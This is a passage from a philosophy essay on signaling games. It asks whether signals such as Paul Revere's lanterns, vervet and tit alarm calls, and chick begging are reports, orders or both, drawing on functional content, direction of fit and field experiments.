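A female who ignored displays would do best to refuse everyone, so each party's baseline is 1. When a high-quality male displays, the female receives an average of 1.5, and the male receives 1.5 before the cost of the display and 1.25 after it. When a low-quality male displays, the female's average falls to 0.5. The display therefore has the functional content ⟨1, 0⟩, "high quality", although its informational content is ⟨½, ½⟩. A low-quality male's display is false, and Shea and colleagues call it deception if the female accepts him and attempted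 deception if she refuses.

Shea and colleagues don't count every uninformative signal as deceptive. Skyrms describes a sender who uses the same signal in two states so that the receiver will choose a compromise act, which the sender prefers to the receiver's favourite act in either state. Skyrms calls this deception, but Shea and colleagues count it only as withholding information, because the receiver still does better than the baseline in both states and the signal's functional content, that one of the two states obtains, is true.

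### When the parties gain in different states

The definition works less well when the sender and receiver have different interests. If both gain in the same states but by different amounts, their vectors differ. Taking the smaller gain gives a single vector for their common interest, but Shea and colleagues accept that a modeller could report the two vectors separately.

Sometimes a signal benefits both sender and receiver on average, though they never both gain in the same state. In an example that a referee suggested, the sender uses one signal for two equally likely states. In one state the sender receives 5 and the receiver nothing, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. Each averages 2.5, which is better than the 2 they would each get without signals. The signal has one functional content for the sender, another for the receiver and none that they share.

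Merging the two states would give them a shared content, but Shea and colleagues can't find a rule for when to merge states that wouldn't also make every imperfect code look perfect. The example suggests that the problem lies in testing one state at a time. The signal stays in use because of the two states together, since each party gains enough in one to make up for what it loses in the other.

Costly signals cause another difficulty. The Sir Philip Sidney game has equilibria in which only needy senders signal, but the signal is so costly that both parties would be better off without it. The signal then has no functional content, even though it identifies the sender's need perfectly and the donor responds to it. Birch's account would give it the content "I am needy". Shea and colleagues suggest comparing such equilibria with nearby situations in which both parties do worse, but they don't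 develop the idea.

### Extending the calculation to acts

Shea and colleagues' vectors cover only states. This is typical of philosophical work on representation, which Ward (2026) says has concentrated on representations of what the world is like. The same method extends to acts, where each act's entry is its probability given the signal times the average gain when the receiver performs it, divided by the total as before.

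In the original game, one lantern has the vector ⟨1, 0⟩ for both states and acts, so it remains ambiguous. In the game with two bridges, the calculation creates an ambiguity. Judged by amounts of information, one lantern could look more like an order than a report, because it leaves two states possible but leads to only one act. Its functional content, however, includes only one state, the north road, and only one act, going to the north bridge.

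It does not help either to measure information relative to the function of whoever uses it, as Mann (2018) recommends in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*. When engineers encode a string of symbols so that someone else can recover it, for example, Mann describes the encoded version as an instruction for recovering the string or, equivalently, as information about what the string was.

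### Separate conditions for the two contents

A theory can also give each signal both an indicative and an imperative content and define the two differently. In the simplest version, which Franke's *Signal meaning* attributes to Lewis, the indicative content is the states in which the sender uses the signal, and the imperative content is the acts the signal triggers. These definitions are like Blume and Board's. Under them, every signal in a signaling system has both contents.

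In Millikan's theory, as Artiga describes it, a signal must stand between a sender whose function is to help the receiver and a receiver whose function is to produce certain effects. The signal's descriptive content is the state that must appear in the simplest explanation of the receiver's past successes. Its imperative content is the effect it is supposed to produce in the receiver. One lantern describes a land attack because preparing for one has worked only when the British came by land. It also directs Revere to prepare for a land attack.

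Artiga's argument that all representations must have both descriptive and imperative content follows from these conditions. A signal has descriptive content only if it is supposed to produce an effect, because otherwise there would be no success to explain. Any signal that is supposed to produce an effect also has imperative content.

One reply is that some signals have no particular effect. Artiga imagines beavers that respond to a warning splash by hiding, fleeing, attacking, guarding the burrow or stopping to think. All these responses are useful only if there is a predator, so the splash has the indicative content that a predator is present. Artiga argues that it still has imperative content, because under the theory the state can be identified only from a definite set of responses that all depend on it. This is right, but an order to hide, flee, attack, stand guard or think would be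 very weak. Artiga allows that the imperative content may be less determinate in such cases.

Nicholas Shea later used both function and information to distinguish directive from descriptive content. His account starts with outcomes that a system reliably achieves and that evolution, learning or something similar has stabilised, such as a successful defence. A signal has the directive content "bring about C" if it carries information about C and the fact that it produces C helps explain how the system achieves those outcomes. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if it carries information about C and the fact that C obtains when the signal occurs helps explain how the system achieves them, in some way that does not depend on the signal producing C.

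The last condition avoids a problem with Skyrms's information about acts, which made every order also a prediction that the receiver would obey it. But a signal can still describe an act that it causes. Suppose a cook also watches the belfry and takes food to wherever Revere's men are going. The cook's plan works because the men will be there, and it would work equally well if something other than the lantern had sent them. One lantern is therefore a description of where the men will be for the cook, as well as an order to Revere about where to send them.

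Shea developed this account mainly for the internal parts of organisms, but he also applies it to the dance honeybees use to direct others to nectar. The dance has both indicative and imperative content, as does the one-lantern signal in the original game. The lantern brings about Revere's preparations, which succeed because the British are coming by land, a condition the lantern did not cause.

In *Meaning and Emotion*, Bonard (2021) proposes the notion of teleocoded meaning. A signal's teleocoded meaning is the information that a code links to it and that it has the function of conveying, provided that genetic or cultural evolution best explains how it performs this function. Paul Revere's actual lanterns do not meet the last condition, because he and his friends designed the code themselves. The same code would meet it if it had spread through a population by the replicator dynamics.

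Teleocoded meaning can outlast functional content. Bonard imagines monkeys that still give their eagle call in a place where eagles have almost disappeared. The call now wastes energy and helps nobody, so the system is no longer at equilibrium and the call has no functional content. According to Bonard, the call still means that an eagle is present, because its evolved function is to convey this.

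Bonard allows teleocoded meaning to be indicative, imperative or both, but the three conditions don't determine which. Trees respond to chemical stress signals from other trees, and Bonard leaves open whether these signals mean "there is a threat" or "protect yourselves". If a tree used the same chemicals to signal from its roots to its leaves, this might favour the first reading, since no other tree would be involved, but the signal could still mean that the leaves should protect themselves. Bonard finds the imperative reading clearer when the sender's behaviour reveals a goal, as when a baby reaches for a toy and looks imploringly at an adult. An evolved sexton who only hangs lanterns gives no such evidence of a goal.

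### Can either content occur alone?

In the original game, one lantern has both indicative and imperative content on every account that settles the question. The results differ in some of the richer games from earlier sections. The table below shows the vectors for one lantern, using the extended calculation for the vector for acts.

| Game | Vector for states | Vector for acts | Content by the vectors | Content by Artiga's conditions |
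|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | ⟨1, 0⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩ | Both | Both |
| Sexton reports the route, and Revere knows his task | ⟨1, 0⟩ | ⟨½, ½⟩ | Indicative only | Both |
| Sexton names the place, and Revere knows neither route nor task | ⟨½, 0, 0, ½⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩ | Both | Both |
| Sexton chooses which of two interchangeable riders goes, whatever the British do | ⟨½, ½⟩ | ⟨1, 0⟩ | Imperative only | Both |

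When Revere knows whether he has to meet or avoid the British, a lantern that reports the route supports going to the road and going to the shore equally. The vector for acts rules nothing out, so only the indicative content remains. Shea's later account gives the same result, because the lantern carries no information about where Revere will go. One could object that the lantern still carries a conditional order to go to the road if he has to meet the British and to the shore if he has to avoid them. Artiga notes that Millikan takes this view of a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. If such conditional orders count as imperative content, hardly any report is purely indicative.

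Purely imperative signals are harder to find. When the sexton names the place, the result again depends on whether the modeller includes Revere's task in the state. The table includes it, so the vector for states has four entries. If the state is only the route, the vector becomes ⟨½, ½⟩ and the lantern is purely imperative.

The signals to the interchangeable riders come closest, because their content does not concern the British, however finely the modeller divides up British movements. But Artiga argues that the success of any act a signal is supposed to produce will depend on some condition, and here the condition is that the other man stays behind. One lantern could therefore also mean "the other man is staying". Shea's later account would allow this too, because the lanterns in the other window keep the other man at home. Functional content excludes it only because Shea and colleagues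 define states as facts settled independently of the players.

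## Direction of fit compared with the game-theoretic criteria

Before Lewis wrote about signaling, philosophers already had a way to tell reports from orders, which came from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. The mistake is in the record if the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase. Frost (2012) quotes the passage in full in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man's wife gave him the list as an order or he wrote it himself to express his own intention.

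Nearly two decades later, Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* used the example to help sort speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as promising or apologising) into five classes. The detective's record has a word-to-world direction of fit, because the words have to match the world. The shopping list has a world-to-word direction, because the man has to make the world match the words.

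| Class | Example | Direction of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Stating that it is raining | Word-to-world |
| Directives | Ordering someone to leave | World-to-word |
| Commissives | Promising to pay | World-to-word |
| Expressives | Apologising for stepping on a toe | None |
| Declarations | "You're fired" | Both |

Searle would have liked to base his whole classification of speech acts on direction of fit, but orders and promises have the same direction, even though an order tries to get the hearer to act and a promise commits the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts* adds that direction of fit can't separate an assertion from a conjecture, although "How do you know?" is a fair reply only to the assertion.

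Declarations resemble pushmi-pullyu representations only slightly, in that both have two directions of fit. Saying "You're fired" makes it true that you are fired, whereas a pushmi-pullyu representation such as a hen's food call does not make it true that there is food.

### Attempts to define the two directions

Searle later explained direction of fit in terms of responsibility. You can fix a mistaken belief by changing it, but you can't fix an unfulfilled desire that way, so the mismatch is, "so to speak, the fault of the world". This is hard to take literally, since nobody thinks the world ought to change to suit a desire to commit murder. Frost points out that Anscombe never blamed the world. A man who accidentally picks up margarine instead of butter has made a mistake, but there is no mistake if the shop has no butter.

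Humberstone (1992) tried to explain where the "ought" comes from. On his account, believing something involves intending not to believe it if it is false, and wanting something involves intending that it happen. Frost objects that people have desires they don't intend to satisfy. Also, intentions have the world-to-word direction, so the account relies on what it is meant to explain.

Michael Smith avoided the "ought" by appealing to dispositions. A belief that there is butter in the basket tends to disappear when you see that there is none, while a desire for butter in the basket tends to survive and makes you inclined to put some there. Frost gives counterexamples to both claims. A belief that a friend is innocent can survive much contrary evidence, and a desire for a car to be red right now tends to fade when you see that it isn't. Smith's definition also allows for a state that, like a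 belief, disappears in the face of contrary evidence but, like a desire, moves people to act.

David Velleman suggested that beliefs are caused by what they represent, whereas choices cause what they represent. But tomorrow's weather does not cause today's belief about it, and believing that you are a failure can help make you one.

Frost concludes that philosophers should give up direction of fit and keep Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance. This distinction is enough for a comparison with the criteria for signals, because we can still use it to determine where to look for the mistake.

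### Where the mistake is in a signaling game

Anscombe's two lists fit into two different signaling games. Suppose that the detective is working for a client.

| Sender | State | Signal | Receiver's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | What is in the basket | The record | What the client does after reading it |
| Wife | What the household needs | The shopping list | What the man puts in the basket |

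The basket is a state in the first game and an act in the second. But the wife's list also has to match a state, which is what the household needs. If she writes "margarine" when it needs butter, the mistake is in the list. So a signal has a direction of fit only in relation to something else, and Anscombe's lists differ in direction because she compares both with the basket.

One lantern therefore has both directions of fit. It has to match how the British are coming, and Revere's preparations have to match it. Velleman's and Smith's later definitions give the same result. In Velleman's terms, the British approach causes the signal, and the signal causes the preparations. In Smith's terms, a sexton who realises he was wrong about the British will change the signal, but if he sees Revere preparing for the wrong attack, he will leave it unchanged.

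Unlike the amount of information, direction of fit helps separate orders from predictions. A British spy who uses the lantern to predict Revere's preparations is like the detective, and Revere is like the shopper.

The payoffs don't show whose mistake it is either. Both men receive 0 whether the sexton hangs the wrong number of lanterns or Revere misreads the right number. An observer who knows the code can tell who departed from it, but before a code is established, neither man is at fault. If the sexton uses the familiar code and Revere the reversed one, either man can raise both payoffs from 0 to 1 by switching to the other's code.

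Evolution does not favour correcting one side either. Under the replicator dynamics, the side with the smaller majority changes, whatever the signals are about. If 90% of senders but only 30% of receivers use the familiar code, the receivers will adopt it. If the shares are 70% and 10%, the senders will abandon it.

Different payoffs for sender and receiver would show who loses from a signal, but not who is at fault. Franke, in *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, discusses female *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. In Franke's simplified game, the predator, as sender, then receives 1 and the male, as receiver, gets 0. Franke explains why this is misuse by looking at the history of the flash. A signal means a state if senders came to use it in that state because of how receivers responded, and receivers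 came to respond that way because senders used it there. Males evolved to approach flashes because potential mates make them, not because predators do, so the flash means that a mate is present.

The sender is at fault under Franke's definition, but only because that definition is about states. Under a similar definition for acts, a receiver would be at fault if its response had not helped the sender's rule to evolve. A signal's history can therefore show that someone has misused it, but not whether it is a report or an order.

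### One signal under each criterion

One way to add fault to the game is to let the militia fine people for mistakes, as in the earlier example of disobeying an order. In the game where the sexton knows both the British route and Revere's task, and Revere knows neither, the sexton hangs one lantern if Revere is needed at the road and two if he is needed at the shore.

By the direction-of-fit criterion, a single lantern is an order to go to the road if the militia fines only Revere, for going to the wrong place after seeing it. It is a report that Revere is needed at the road if the militia fines only the sexton, for hanging one lantern when Revere is needed at the shore. It is both if the militia fines whichever man departs from the code. Nobody pays a fine as long as both men follow the code, so they behave the same way in all three versions.

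The table compares these results with the other criteria, counting Revere's task as part of the state.

| Criterion | What it finds for one lantern | Verdict | Direction of fit agrees if the militia fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The code leaves neither man a choice | Either | Whoever departs from the code |
| Deliberation | The sexton works out the place and Revere just goes | Imperative | Only Revere |
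| Information in bits | 1 bit about the state and 1 about the act | Both | Whoever departs from the code |
| Information as shares | Half the uncertainty about the state and all of it about the act | Imperative | Only Revere |
| What stays constant | One act but two possible states | Imperative | Only Revere |
| Private information | Revere knows nothing that would change where he should go | Imperative | Only Revere |
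| Chen's marker | Revere can act on the signal alone | Imperative | Only Revere |
| Functional content | Two states and one act | Both | Whoever departs from the code |

The fines don't affect any of these verdicts, so none of the other criteria can agree with direction of fit in every version of the game. If the militia fines only the sexton, they all disagree with it. The other criteria depend on how the players divide knowledge and work, or on why they keep using the signal, while direction of fit depends on what happens after a mistake.

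The disagreement would matter less if the sexton reported the route and Revere knew his own task. The lantern would then be indicative under most of the criteria, and the militia would have no obvious reason to fine Revere for disobeying it, since the lantern alone would not determine where he should go.

Fines don't fully account for fault, though. An unfair militia can fine the sexton for Revere's mistakes. Even a fair militia has to decide whether to compare the lantern with the situation or with what Revere does, and by deciding, it already treats the lantern as a report or an order. Fines are good evidence of how people treat a signal, but they don't explain why people treat it that way.

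### Are assertions directives to believe something?

Direction of fit makes the speaker responsible for matching an assertion to the world, but speakers usually want something from their hearers too. *Speech Acts*, by Harris, Fogal and Moss, describes two families of theories that define speech acts by the responses they are meant to produce. For intentionalists, asserting something means intending the hearer to believe it, and directing someone to do something means intending them to do it. For functionalists such as Millikan, a speech act's purpose can instead come from the effects that explain why people keep using that form of speech. Harris and colleagues count work on signaling games as a kind of functionalism.

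If believing is another response a speaker can ask for, assertions could be a kind of directive. Bertrand Russell proposed this in 1940, when he wrote that a mere statement should begin with "know that". In *Directing Thought*, Schiller defends a modified version of Russell's view, in which whatever makes something an assertion also makes it a directive. Schiller doesn't think that "It is raining" literally means "Know that it is raining".

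The argument combines intentionalism with Robert Stalnaker's view that assertions are attempts to change the common ground, the body of information that people in a conversation share. People can add something to the common ground without believing it, as long as they accept it. Accepting it involves being ready to act as though it is true, and people can have practical reasons to do this. For instance, Revere might act as though the British are coming by sea because a surprise there would be worse, even if he thinks a land attack is more likely. Schiller defines a directive as an attempt to get someone to do something for practical reasons, so an assertion is a directive to act as though something is true. The definition is restricted to practical reasons because the thesis would be trivial if any change of mind counted as doing something.

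All this is compatible with a signaling model that distinguishes a report of the route from an instruction about where to go. If the signal tells Revere to act as though the British are coming by land, where he goes still depends on his task, whereas a signal that names the place settles where he goes. Calling both signals directives would not remove the original distinction, which would become one between two kinds of directive.

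An assertion also has to meet a standard that the hearer can't satisfy by complying. Suppose the British come by sea, but the sexton reports that they are coming by land, and Revere acts as though this is true. Revere has complied fully with the directive, but the report is still false. Schiller can accept this, because the thesis allows assertions to differ from other directives.

Schiller also concludes that directives are more basic than assertions, but signaling games offer little support for this. A signal translated as "Prepare for a land attack" could just as well be translated as an assertion that preparing for a land attack is best, and the basic game treats the two translations alike. Schiller's argument is about speakers with intentions and a common ground, which players in a signaling game need not have, so this does not refute it.

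### Why people might hold one side responsible

Cultural evolution may explain why communities hold speakers and hearers to different standards. In *The cultural evolution of speech act norms*, Green (2025) proposes an account of how the practice of assertion evolved and a shorter one for imperatives. Green argues that both practices are adaptive in the communities that have them and therefore not arbitrary, contrary to what convention-based theories of speech acts imply. In earlier work, Green suggested that cultural evolution shaped assertion to help people pass on information reliably.

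A practice can be both adaptive and arbitrary. The lantern code is adaptive, but the reversed code would have worked equally well. To show that a practice is not arbitrary, Green needs to explain why the alternatives would do worse.

The lantern game can supply one if looking out for the British takes effort. Suppose this effort lowers the sexton's payoff by 0.6. He receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if he looks and ½ if he doesn't look and always hangs one lantern, so he won't look. This reduces the two men's combined payoff from 1.4 to 1. A fine of f for hanging the wrong number of lanterns lowers his payoff from not looking to ½ − f/2, so he does better by looking if the fine is above 0.2. Fining Revere for the sexton's mistakes would not have this effect.

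The fine could be a loss of credibility. Graham's *Assertions, Handicaps, and Social Norms* (2020) responds to Green's earlier proposal that the norms of assertion work as handicaps, burdens that keep signals honest because dishonest senders can't easily bear them. Graham argues that the norms are better described as deterrents, which penalize people only if they break the norm. The sexton's fine is a deterrent in this sense.

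If the effort falls on Revere instead, perhaps because he has to cross the river to see the belfry, the same calculation applies. If looking lowers his payoff by 0.6, he would rather always prepare for a land attack than look, and a fine above 0.2 for not doing what the lanterns require would change his mind. The code is the same as before, but the community now has a reason to hold Revere responsible for mismatches, so the lanterns are orders by direction of fit.

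## Animal alarm calls and begging

Direction of fit is hard to apply to animals because they have no formal penalties for false alarms. Most of the other criteria need only facts about behaviour, and biologists have collected many of these. Their best-known case is the vervet, an African monkey that gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

### The vervet playback experiments

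A monkey that climbs a tree after a leopard call may have seen the leopard itself. To rule this out, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980, *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*) played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around. They filmed monkeys from three groups in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, for 10 seconds before and after each call. The table shows in how many of the 88 trials at least one monkey spent longer on a behavior after the call than before it.

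| Monkeys' position | Call | Trials | Ran up a tree, or higher in it | Ran into cover, or out of the tree | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| On the ground | Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| On the ground | Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| In a tree | Leopard | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| In a tree | Eagle | 17 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| In a tree | Snake | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

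The responses suit the predators, since leopards ambush monkeys on the ground, eagles swoop on them, and a python is dangerous mainly to a monkey that hasn't noticed it. Making the calls longer, shorter or equally loud did not remove the differences in response, so the calls did not seem to express only different degrees of fear. Seyfarth and colleagues concluded that the monkeys responded as though each call stood for a different kind of external danger.

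The differences are only statistical, though. Monkeys on the ground ran up a tree in fewer than half of the leopard trials. Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, found even weaker effects in two larger groups in South Africa. Across 154 responses to recorded eagle and land-predator calls, monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker 94 times, showed no visible response 20 times and tried to escape only 40 times. Only 22 of the 40 escape attempts suited the predator. The loudspeaker was about 32 metres away on average, compared with about 15 at Amboseli, and monkeys were more likely to take evasive action when it was closer. Distance may therefore explain why so few monkeys fled, but not why so many of the escape attempts were wrong for the predator.

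### Functional reference

Biologists call a signal functionally referential if animals typically give it in response to a specific kind of thing, such as an eagle, and it produces a specific response even when that thing is absent (Fischer 2020, *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*). The term leaves open whether the signal works like a word in the animals' minds.

The first condition for functional reference concerns the sender's rule, and the second concerns the receiver's. The lanterns meet both, since one lantern goes with a land attack and makes Revere prepare for a land attack whether or not the British are coming. So functional reference can't show that a call is a report. *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (2025) found that males responded to recorded alarm calls with appropriate anti-predator behaviour, but this can't show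 that the calls are reports either.

Few species clearly meet the first condition. Snowdon (2020) is struck by how rarely researchers have found clear predator-specific alarms in species other than vervets. Even the vervets' calls are less specific than they first seemed. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) analysed the original recordings by computer. The analysis matched 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right predator, but when the researchers added calls from fights, it matched only 71.4% of calls to the right situation.

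In 2012 Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer argued that the concept of functional reference "has outlived its usefulness and become a red herring" in research on the origins of language. On their view, alarm calls have natural meaning, in the way that smoke means fire. Listeners learn what tends to accompany a call, as they can with almost any sound. Green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, gave alarm calls when researchers flew a drone over them. In the following days they scanned the sky when they heard a recording of the drone, even though the drone was not referring to anything.

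The philosopher Andrea Scarantino replied that a call can function referentially without being specific to one kind of predator. *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* (Price and Fischer, 2013) describes his proposal as saying that the less specific a call is, the more its listeners need context to work out what it means. Wheeler and Fischer had said something similar, so the two sides disagree more about whether to keep the term than about monkeys. Scarantino's theory of information explains how context helps. Like Skyrms's, it is about changes in probability, but it measures them relative to what the listener already knows.

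Scarantino's definition answers the complaint about specificity, but it brings back the problem with the lanterns. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, objects that an eagle call also changes the probability that the listener will flee and that the caller will stop feeding, so by this definition it carries information about these too. Some biologists call a signal's information about states "broadcast information" and its information about responses "transmitted information". Stegmann dismisses the second as a measure of content because people don't normally take signals to be about their effects on receivers, but that assumes the signals are not directives.

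### Evidence that alarm calls are imperatives

Ground squirrels provide some of the best evidence for an imperative reading. Belding's and California ground squirrels usually have one kind of call for hawks and another for mammals on the ground, and Ducheminsky reports that both species react to hawks with more urgency. The exceptions to this pattern are stronger evidence, because a squirrel with a mammal close behind it may give the "hawk" call, and one that sees a distant hawk may give the "mammal" call. Each call therefore goes with one degree of urgency but two kinds of predator, so it looks imperative by the constancy criterion.

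However, how soon an attack will come is also a fact about the world. If the modeller divides the states into "little time" and "plenty of time" instead of "hawk" and "mammal", each call again corresponds to one state and one act. The squirrels show that the calls don't indicate the type of predator, but a call could still indicate how soon an attack will come.

Some monkey calls raise a similar doubt. Female green monkeys chirp at both leopards and snakes. Price and Fischer found that the leopard chirps were longer and started at a higher pitch. Calls in many species change in the same way when the caller is more aroused. A listener that climbs a tree after a leopard chirp may be reacting only to the call's urgency.

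A leopard call sends some vervets straight up a tree, whereas a snake call mostly makes them look at the ground, which gives them a chance to find the snake before deciding what to do. Under the deliberation criterion, this difference suggests that the leopard call is imperative and the snake call indicative, although "look down" is itself an order that a monkey could obey at once. Huttegger's test also requires the caller to deliberate for the leopard call to be imperative.

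Leopards also hear the vervets' leopard call. Isbell and Bidner (2016) tracked vervets and leopards in Laikipia, Kenya, with GPS collars, and found that leopards within 200 metres moved away after the monkeys called. If the leopard counts as a receiver, the same call makes one receiver climb and another leave, as at Zollman's a-equilibrium. The leopard already knows that a leopard is present, but it learns from the call that the monkeys have seen it. The state that the two receivers have in common is therefore that a monkey has detected a leopard.

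### When the same call gets different responses

Vervets also respond differently depending on where they are, as Enstam and Isbell (2002) emphasise. In the playback experiments, an eagle call made monkeys on the ground run into bushes and sometimes made monkeys in trees run out of them. The responses vary although the predator is the same, which favours reading the call as an assertion. But both groups could be obeying a single order to get under cover, just as Revere could obey "avoid them" by going to either the road or the shore.

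The calls of Japanese tits are harder to treat simply as orders. The ornithologist Toshitaka Suzuki (not the Suzuki of the supervisor model) found that these birds have a call they use only for snakes. In a 2011 study, nestlings that heard it jumped out of the nest hole, which is their best chance if a snake is climbing in. Adults that hear it look at the ground as if searching for the snake. "Get out" and "look down" have little in common except that both are useful against snakes. An order that covered both would have to be something like "do what you should do about a snake", which includes the information that a snake is present.

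In a later experiment, published in 2018, Suzuki played the snake call while pulling a stick along the ground or up a tree trunk so that it moved like a snake. Tits approached the stick, but tended not to if they heard other calls or if the stick moved differently. Suzuki concluded that the call brings to mind an image of a snake. It might also be an order to look for one, but a bird could follow that order only if the call somehow identified snakes.

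Other experiments change what listeners already know. Diana monkeys in West Africa call loudly at leopards, which hunt by surprise, but stay quiet when they detect humans, who can shoot them. Guinea fowl give the same alarm call to both. Klaus Zuberbühler let groups of monkeys hear either a leopard or a human, then played them guinea fowl alarms five minutes later. The groups that had heard a leopard called much more than those that had heard a human. The monkeys seem to have treated the alarm as evidence and responded to its likely cause.

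This is good evidence about how the monkeys think, but not about what the guinea fowl's call means. Guinea fowl presumably did not evolve the call to inform monkeys, so the monkeys are like the British spy who watches the belfry. *A primer on information and influence in animal communication* (Stegmann 2013) describes the usual distinction between signals, which evolved to convey information, and cues, which convey it without having evolved to do so.

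In an experiment published in 1999, Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth played female Diana monkeys a male's eagle alarm and, five minutes later, the shriek of an eagle. These females called less at the shriek than females that had first heard a leopard alarm, as though they already knew about the eagle. If the alarm had been only an instruction to take cover, they would have had no reason to call less. As in the mushroom game, information about the state remained useful for a second decision.

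Price and Fischer found a similar delay with green monkeys. They showed ten monkeys a model leopard, a model snake or nothing, and then played leopard or snake chirps up to an hour later. Leopard chirps made the monkeys more likely to climb above two metres. What they had seen earlier had no significant effect on whether they climbed, but it did affect how long they stayed in the tree. They mostly stayed for more than 200 seconds only if they had both seen the leopard and heard a leopard chirp. With ten subjects, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the first response. But if the result is right, a monkey may climb as if following an order and only later use the chirp as evidence.

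Context affected vervets' immediate responses to barks in one experiment. Male vervets in South Africa bark at land predators and during fights with other groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played barks to eight females, once during such a fight, in which the female was not taking part, and once when all was quiet. Each female heard the same recording both times. During fights, the females looked towards the loudspeaker for less time and were less vigilant. Half of them startled when there was no fight, but none did during fights. None fled in either condition.

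The females probably took the bark to be about the fight. They could also have taken it as an order to someone else, since Deshpande and colleagues suggest that females may have thought it was directed at the neighbouring group. Either inference can be wrong. In another fight, monkeys at the front gave alarm calls at a real jackal, but those further back hardly reacted, and the jackal's target escaped up a tree only at the last moment.

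Responses to alarm calls also depend on the listener's needs. *Contextual alarm responses*, a study of a species that posts sentinels, reports that animals were more likely to respond to alarm calls when they had received extra food and so had less need to forage. They therefore weigh the call against their hunger, which the caller need not know about. This resembles the game in which the sexton reported the route and only Revere knew his own task. The finding is weaker evidence of indicative content than the tits' responses, because a hungry animal could also understand an order and ignore it.

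Some apparent evidence that animal calls have indicative content is also compatible with an imperative reading. Cheney and Seyfarth argue that monkeys compare calls by meaning, not just by sound. In their tests, vervets that had learned to ignore one monkey's false calls about a neighbouring group also ignored that monkey's different-sounding call about neighbours. But the two calls may share imperative content as well as indicative content.

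### Influence without content

Some biologists think all these readings give animal signals too much content. Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan argue that signals evolved to influence receivers, and that talk of encoded information is a misleading metaphor taken from language. According to Owren and Rendall, the sudden onset and harsh sound of many alarm calls act directly on a listener's attention and emotions. Listeners can also learn through conditioning to associate particular calls with what usually follows.

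Ducheminsky tested this idea and found that about 77% of first responses to vervet alarm calls included a startle. None of the responses to other sounds did, including those to the alarm calls of baboons, antelopes and birds, which have some of the same acoustic features. Harsh sound alone therefore can't explain the startles. Vervets may have learned to associate their own alarms with danger, or their hearing may be especially sensitive to them. Deshpande and colleagues' result also suggests that sound alone isn't enough, because identical recordings startled some females in quiet conditions but none during fights.

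A call would not be an imperative just because it influences the receiver's behavior. A loud bang can make someone jump without ordering them to, because the jump is a reflex and an order is something the receiver can disobey.

Proponents of the influence view also have to explain why receivers keep responding. If fleeing from eagle calls did not help monkeys avoid eagles, evolution or learning would eventually stop them from doing it. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, notes that most biologists who define signals by their influence still use information to explain why receivers respond. The explanation of the monkeys' response mentions the eagle, which is all that functional content requires. So a biologist can reject the idea that calls encode messages and still accept that the eagle call has functional content.

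Receivers don't always respond to a signal because of what it correlates with. Male túngara frogs add a "chuck" to their mating call, and on one account the chuck evolved because it exploited an existing sensitivity in females' ears. If so, the females' response did not first evolve because chucks correlated with anything useful. On this account, influence explains the signal's origin better than information does, although females might since have come to benefit from responding.

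### Begging

When a chick begs, the state is its own need, which its parent cannot observe directly, and the act it asks for is feeding. Its begging can be read equally well as "I'm hungry" or "feed me", as with the sexton who needed food or firewood.

Chicks also have a reason to exaggerate. Charles Godfray's *Signalling of need by offspring to their parents* (1991) shows that begging can still be honest if it reduces the chick's fitness. In a simplified example, a chick has a need n between 1 and 3, and an amount of food y is worth n × ln y to it. Extra food is therefore worth more to a needier chick, but each addition is worth less than the one before. Each unit of food also takes 1 unit of value from the parent's future young.

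The parent values all its young equally, so it wants to maximise n ln y − y and would bring y = n if it knew the need. The chick counts losses to future siblings at only half, because full siblings share half their genes. It would like 2n, twice as much. Suppose that begging as if its need were m costs the chick x(m) and brings it m units of food. Its payoff is then

n ln m − m/2 − x(m).

Begging is honest if this payoff is highest when the need a chick signals, m, equals its true need, n. Setting the slope to zero there gives 1 − ½ − x′(n) = 0, so the chick's loss from begging, x, has to rise by half a unit for each extra unit of need. If the least needy chick loses nothing by begging, x(n) = (n − 1)/2. If a chick with a need of 1 begged as if its need were 2, it would gain 0.69 from the food and lose 0.5 through its siblings, for a net gain of 0.19. But it would also lose 0.5 from the extra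 begging, which would leave it 0.31 worse off than if it had begged honestly.

If all needs are equally likely and the parent ignores begging and always brings 2 units, the chick's average payoff rises from −0.03 to 0.39 and the parent's from −1.03 to −0.61. Chicks do better at every level of need. Honest begging in this example therefore has no functional content, like the costliest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game.

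A young cuckoo needs about as much food as a brood of four reed warblers, but it has only one mouth to show its foster parents. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported putting a single blackbird or song thrush chick, similar in size to a cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker next to the nest played the begging calls of either a cuckoo or a whole brood of reed warblers, they brought as much as they would for a cuckoo. The chick's need had not changed, so the calls caused the extra feeding. The warblers may have been misled about how much food the nest needed, or they may have treated the calls as instructions to bring more.

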